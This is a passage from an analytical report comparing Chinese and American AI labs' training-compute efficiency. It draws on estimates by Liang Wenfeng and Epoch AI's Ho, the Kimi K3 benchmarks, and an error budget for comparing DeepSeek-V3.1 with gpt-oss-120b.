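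Efficiency comparisons also depend on how each country divides its chips among its labs. Azhar and Petrovic count five main frontier labs in the United States and a much larger number of competing developers in China, including the food-delivery company Meituan. A typical Chinese lab may therefore have much less than an eighth of an American lab's compute, which would make Chinese labs look more efficient than the national ratio suggests. ByteDance is an exception because it has far more money and compute than its Chinese rivals.

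### Liang's estimate and Ho's argument

In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data.

Liang's estimate is weak evidence about 2026 because it predates DeepSeek-V3 and was an insider's judgement. But it had a clearer baseline than the 4 to 7 figure, since Liang compared Chinese labs with the best foreign labs of the same period. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, a fourfold disadvantage equals about seven months of progress, the same as the average capability lag that Epoch AI later measured.

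In Epoch AI's newsletter in April 2026, Ho considered whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference through greater efficiency. Ho accepted that a shortage of compute might encourage labs to take useful risks. A lab with huge training runs loses more when an untested idea fails, so it may prefer familiar methods.

Ho counters that labs with more compute can test more ideas, and test them at the scale where they matter. They also pay more, with early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Ho therefore thinks that labs with less compute are, if anything, likely to innovate more slowly.

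Labs can usually copy a method faster than they can invent one. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. But a lab that copies still needs time to work out the method and then perhaps three months to train a new model, and the leaders can copy ideas too. Ho attributes a several-fold efficiency gain to distillation, but concludes that even with this gain, efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold compute gap.

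This argument is about likely causes, and Ho admits that the evidence for it is limited. It also fits most of Exponential View's facts. Chinese labs have much less compute and are several months behind, so any efficiency they have gained has not closed the gap.

The two analyses disagree about how the compute gap has changed. According to Azhar and Petrovic, it has grown from threefold to eightfold since 2023. Chinese models did not fall further behind over the same period, so if the national figures are a fair guide to training compute, Chinese labs must have become more efficient relative to American ones. Ho thinks that the overall gap probably hasn't changed much, and that the gap in training compute has grown, "though not dramatically". If Ho is right, the relative efficiency of Chinese labs has improved little. The disagreement remains unresolved because Ho didn't have good data on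 the labs' total compute.

Astral Codex Ten also finds no strong evidence that DeepSeek's models or Moonshot's Kimi K2 show a Chinese efficiency advantage. It argues that advances in one country quickly reach the other. It estimates that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years, compared with Exponential View's two to three. If a tenfold compute gap is worth one year and Chinese models trail by seven months, Chinese labs would be 2.6 times as efficient, before any correction for timing.

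### Kimi K3: a strong score without a compute figure

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and its results revived the argument about whether China had caught up. Moonshot reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01, who analysed the results, pointed out that Moonshot's selection included a few partly mathematical benchmarks but no serious mathematics ones, and no tests of long documents. Twenty-four of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent.

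Independent scores put K3 close to the American frontier, but its estimated lag depends on the index. It came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On Epoch AI's index, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2, and a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Agent and coding tasks, where K3 is strong, make up more than half of the Artificial Analysis index by weight. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

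The choice of index changes the correction for timing. At a rate of 10-fold a year, the shorter lag corresponds to a factor of about 1.3 in compute and the longer one to a factor of about 2.3 to 2.8. The difference between the two corrections is larger than a 30% efficiency advantage.

K3's efficiency can't be calculated without its training compute, which scaling01 doesn't estimate. The model has 2.8 trillion total parameters. If it used 3% to 6% of them for each token (DeepSeek-V3 uses about 5.5%) and Moonshot trained it on 15 to 35 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb would give between 8 × 10^24 and 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. These inputs are illustrative, and the true values could fall outside these ranges.

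Claude Fable 5, launched 37 days before K3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, 4.5 points above K3. At 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, that lead corresponds to 2.8 times as much compute. K3 would therefore be the more efficient model only if Anthropic had used more than 2.8 times as much compute as Moonshot. Given the uncertainty in the two scores, this break-even ratio could be between about 1.1 and 7.

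Comparing model sizes doesn't settle the question either. scaling01 infers from comments by the chief executive of Cursor, a coding-software company, that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 have around 1.5 trillion parameters. If so, K3 is nearly twice as large as these American competitors. scaling01 also considers K3 less efficient at reasoning than American models, so it may need more inference compute to reach similar scores.

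### Gaps in score, price and efficiency

News reports often express the performance gap between the two countries as a small percentage. Osmonbekov reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead of DeepSeek's. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. It had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year.

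These are differences in score, and a 6% lower score can correspond to very different amounts of compute. The table assumes that the percentages refer to accuracy on a test like MMLU-Pro, and uses the slope from the study of 809 models:

| Leader's score | Compute equivalent of a 2.7% lower score | Compute equivalent of a 6% lower score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 80% | 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold |
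| 90% | 2.0-fold | 4.2-fold |

The conversion doesn't work for a capability index, because the index's zero point is arbitrary. On Epoch AI's index, a score 2.7% below 150 is about 4 points lower, which corresponds to a 2.5-fold difference in compute.

A gap in scores doesn't show which country uses compute more efficiently, because it doesn't account for training compute. Suppose an American model scores 80% and a Chinese model scores 6% less. If both used the same compute, the American training recipe is 2.2 times as efficient. But if the American model used eight times as much, the Chinese recipe is 3.6 times as efficient.

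Lower costs also don't establish that a lab used less compute. Li (2026) writes in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* that leading Chinese models may cost roughly a tenth as much to train as their rivals. As with DeepSeek-V3, such a difference can come from chip prices or accounting as well as from fewer FLOP. Osmonbekov cites the measurement company Larridin, which found that Chinese models handled about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones, but that is the cost of using the models, not training them.

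Much of Exponential View's evidence for Chinese efficiency also concerns running models rather than training them. DeepSeek's compressed attention cut the memory needed for previously read text by more than 93%, which makes a model cheaper to run but doesn't reduce training FLOP by nearly as much. Claude Opus 4.6 cost 11 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro for input and 28 times as much for output. Azhar and Petrovic compare these two models because their performance is similar in some respects. As with o1 and R1, profit margins may explain part of the price difference.

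These national comparisons give multiples, score gaps or differences in cost, and none gives an efficiency gap of several tens of percent. The closest figure is in Huxiu's summary, which says several Chinese labs adopt a change to their recipe only if it improves efficiency by at least 20%. That threshold applies to single changes, which a lab can test internally. If the gains multiplied, a lab would need about 8 such changes to become four times as efficient and 11 to become seven times as efficient. It would gain a lasting advantage only if its American competitors found no comparable improvements.

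### An error budget for one pair of models

DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are a good pair for testing how small a difference in efficiency public evidence can show. Both have open weights, V3.1 came out 16 days after gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Epoch AI labels its compute figures for both "Confident". Those figures are 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP for V3.1 and 4.9 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120b, so DeepSeek looks 36% more efficient on compute alone. But gpt-oss-120b scored 139.6 on the index and V3.1 scored 138.5, which reduces DeepSeek's advantage to about 5%. Correcting for the 16 days, assuming efficiency improves 10-fold a year, turns this into a disadvantage of about 5%.

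The uncertainty is much larger than either number. Errors in an efficiency factor multiply, so it is easier to work with their base-10 logarithms. On that scale a factor of 10 is 1 unit and a factor of 1.3 is 0.114. If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. The table gives rough 90% margins in either direction, first for ordinary public evidence and then for the best evidence that outsiders might realistically get:

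| Source of error | Ordinary evidence: log units | Factor | Better evidence: log units | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.67 | 4.7 | 0.16 | 1.4 |
| Sampling of test questions | 0.52 | 3.3 | 0.07 | 1.2 |
| Training data | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 1.05 |
| Test settings | 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| Release date | 0.12 | 1.3 | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| Combined | 0.93 | 8.6 | 0.29 | 2.0 |

For training compute, the ordinary case uses the margin of error for any two figures labelled "Confident". DeepSeek's figure is probably more accurate than that label implies, because DeepSeek published its parameter and token counts. The better case assumes that both figures are accurate to within 30%, the margin in the European Commission's guidelines.

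A model that gets 80% on a 200-question test might get a few points more or less on another 200 questions of the same kind. For two such models, the 90% margin on the difference is 0.41 log-odds, or 0.52 log units of compute at the slope from the 809-model study. This sampling error is smaller if both models tend to miss the same questions. Epoch AI's index is no more precise for this pair, because each model's interval is almost 8 points wide, making the combined margin about 0.56. The better case uses a test with 12,000 questions, about the size of MMLU-Pro.

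**Training data.** The ordinary margin is a factor of two, which is the effect of test practice that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found on MMLU. The better case assumes that evaluators first give both models the same practice.

The margin for test settings allows for a 2-point effect from the wording of instructions and a twofold difference in how long the models reason. It may be too small for gpt-oss-120b and V3.1. Epoch AI's data include results for gpt-oss-120b at medium and high reasoning effort, and for V3.1 with and without reasoning, but each model has only one index score.

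Release dates are exact, but they don't show when each lab settled on its training recipe. The margin allows for a relative error of six weeks at a 10-fold yearly rate of progress, plus uncertainty about that rate. For two models released seven months apart, Ho's range of yearly rates alone would add an error of 0.41 units, or a factor of 2.6.

With ordinary evidence, DeepSeek's recipe could be anywhere from about nine times less efficient than OpenAI's to eight times more efficient, so even a true fivefold difference could go unnoticed. The better evidence reduces the combined margin to a factor of 2, which is enough to detect a fivefold difference but not a 30% one. Averaging over many wordings and matching the models' reasoning length would reduce the margin to about 1.6. Even if compute were the only remaining source of error, detecting a 30% difference would require both labs' compute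 figures to be accurate to within about 20%.
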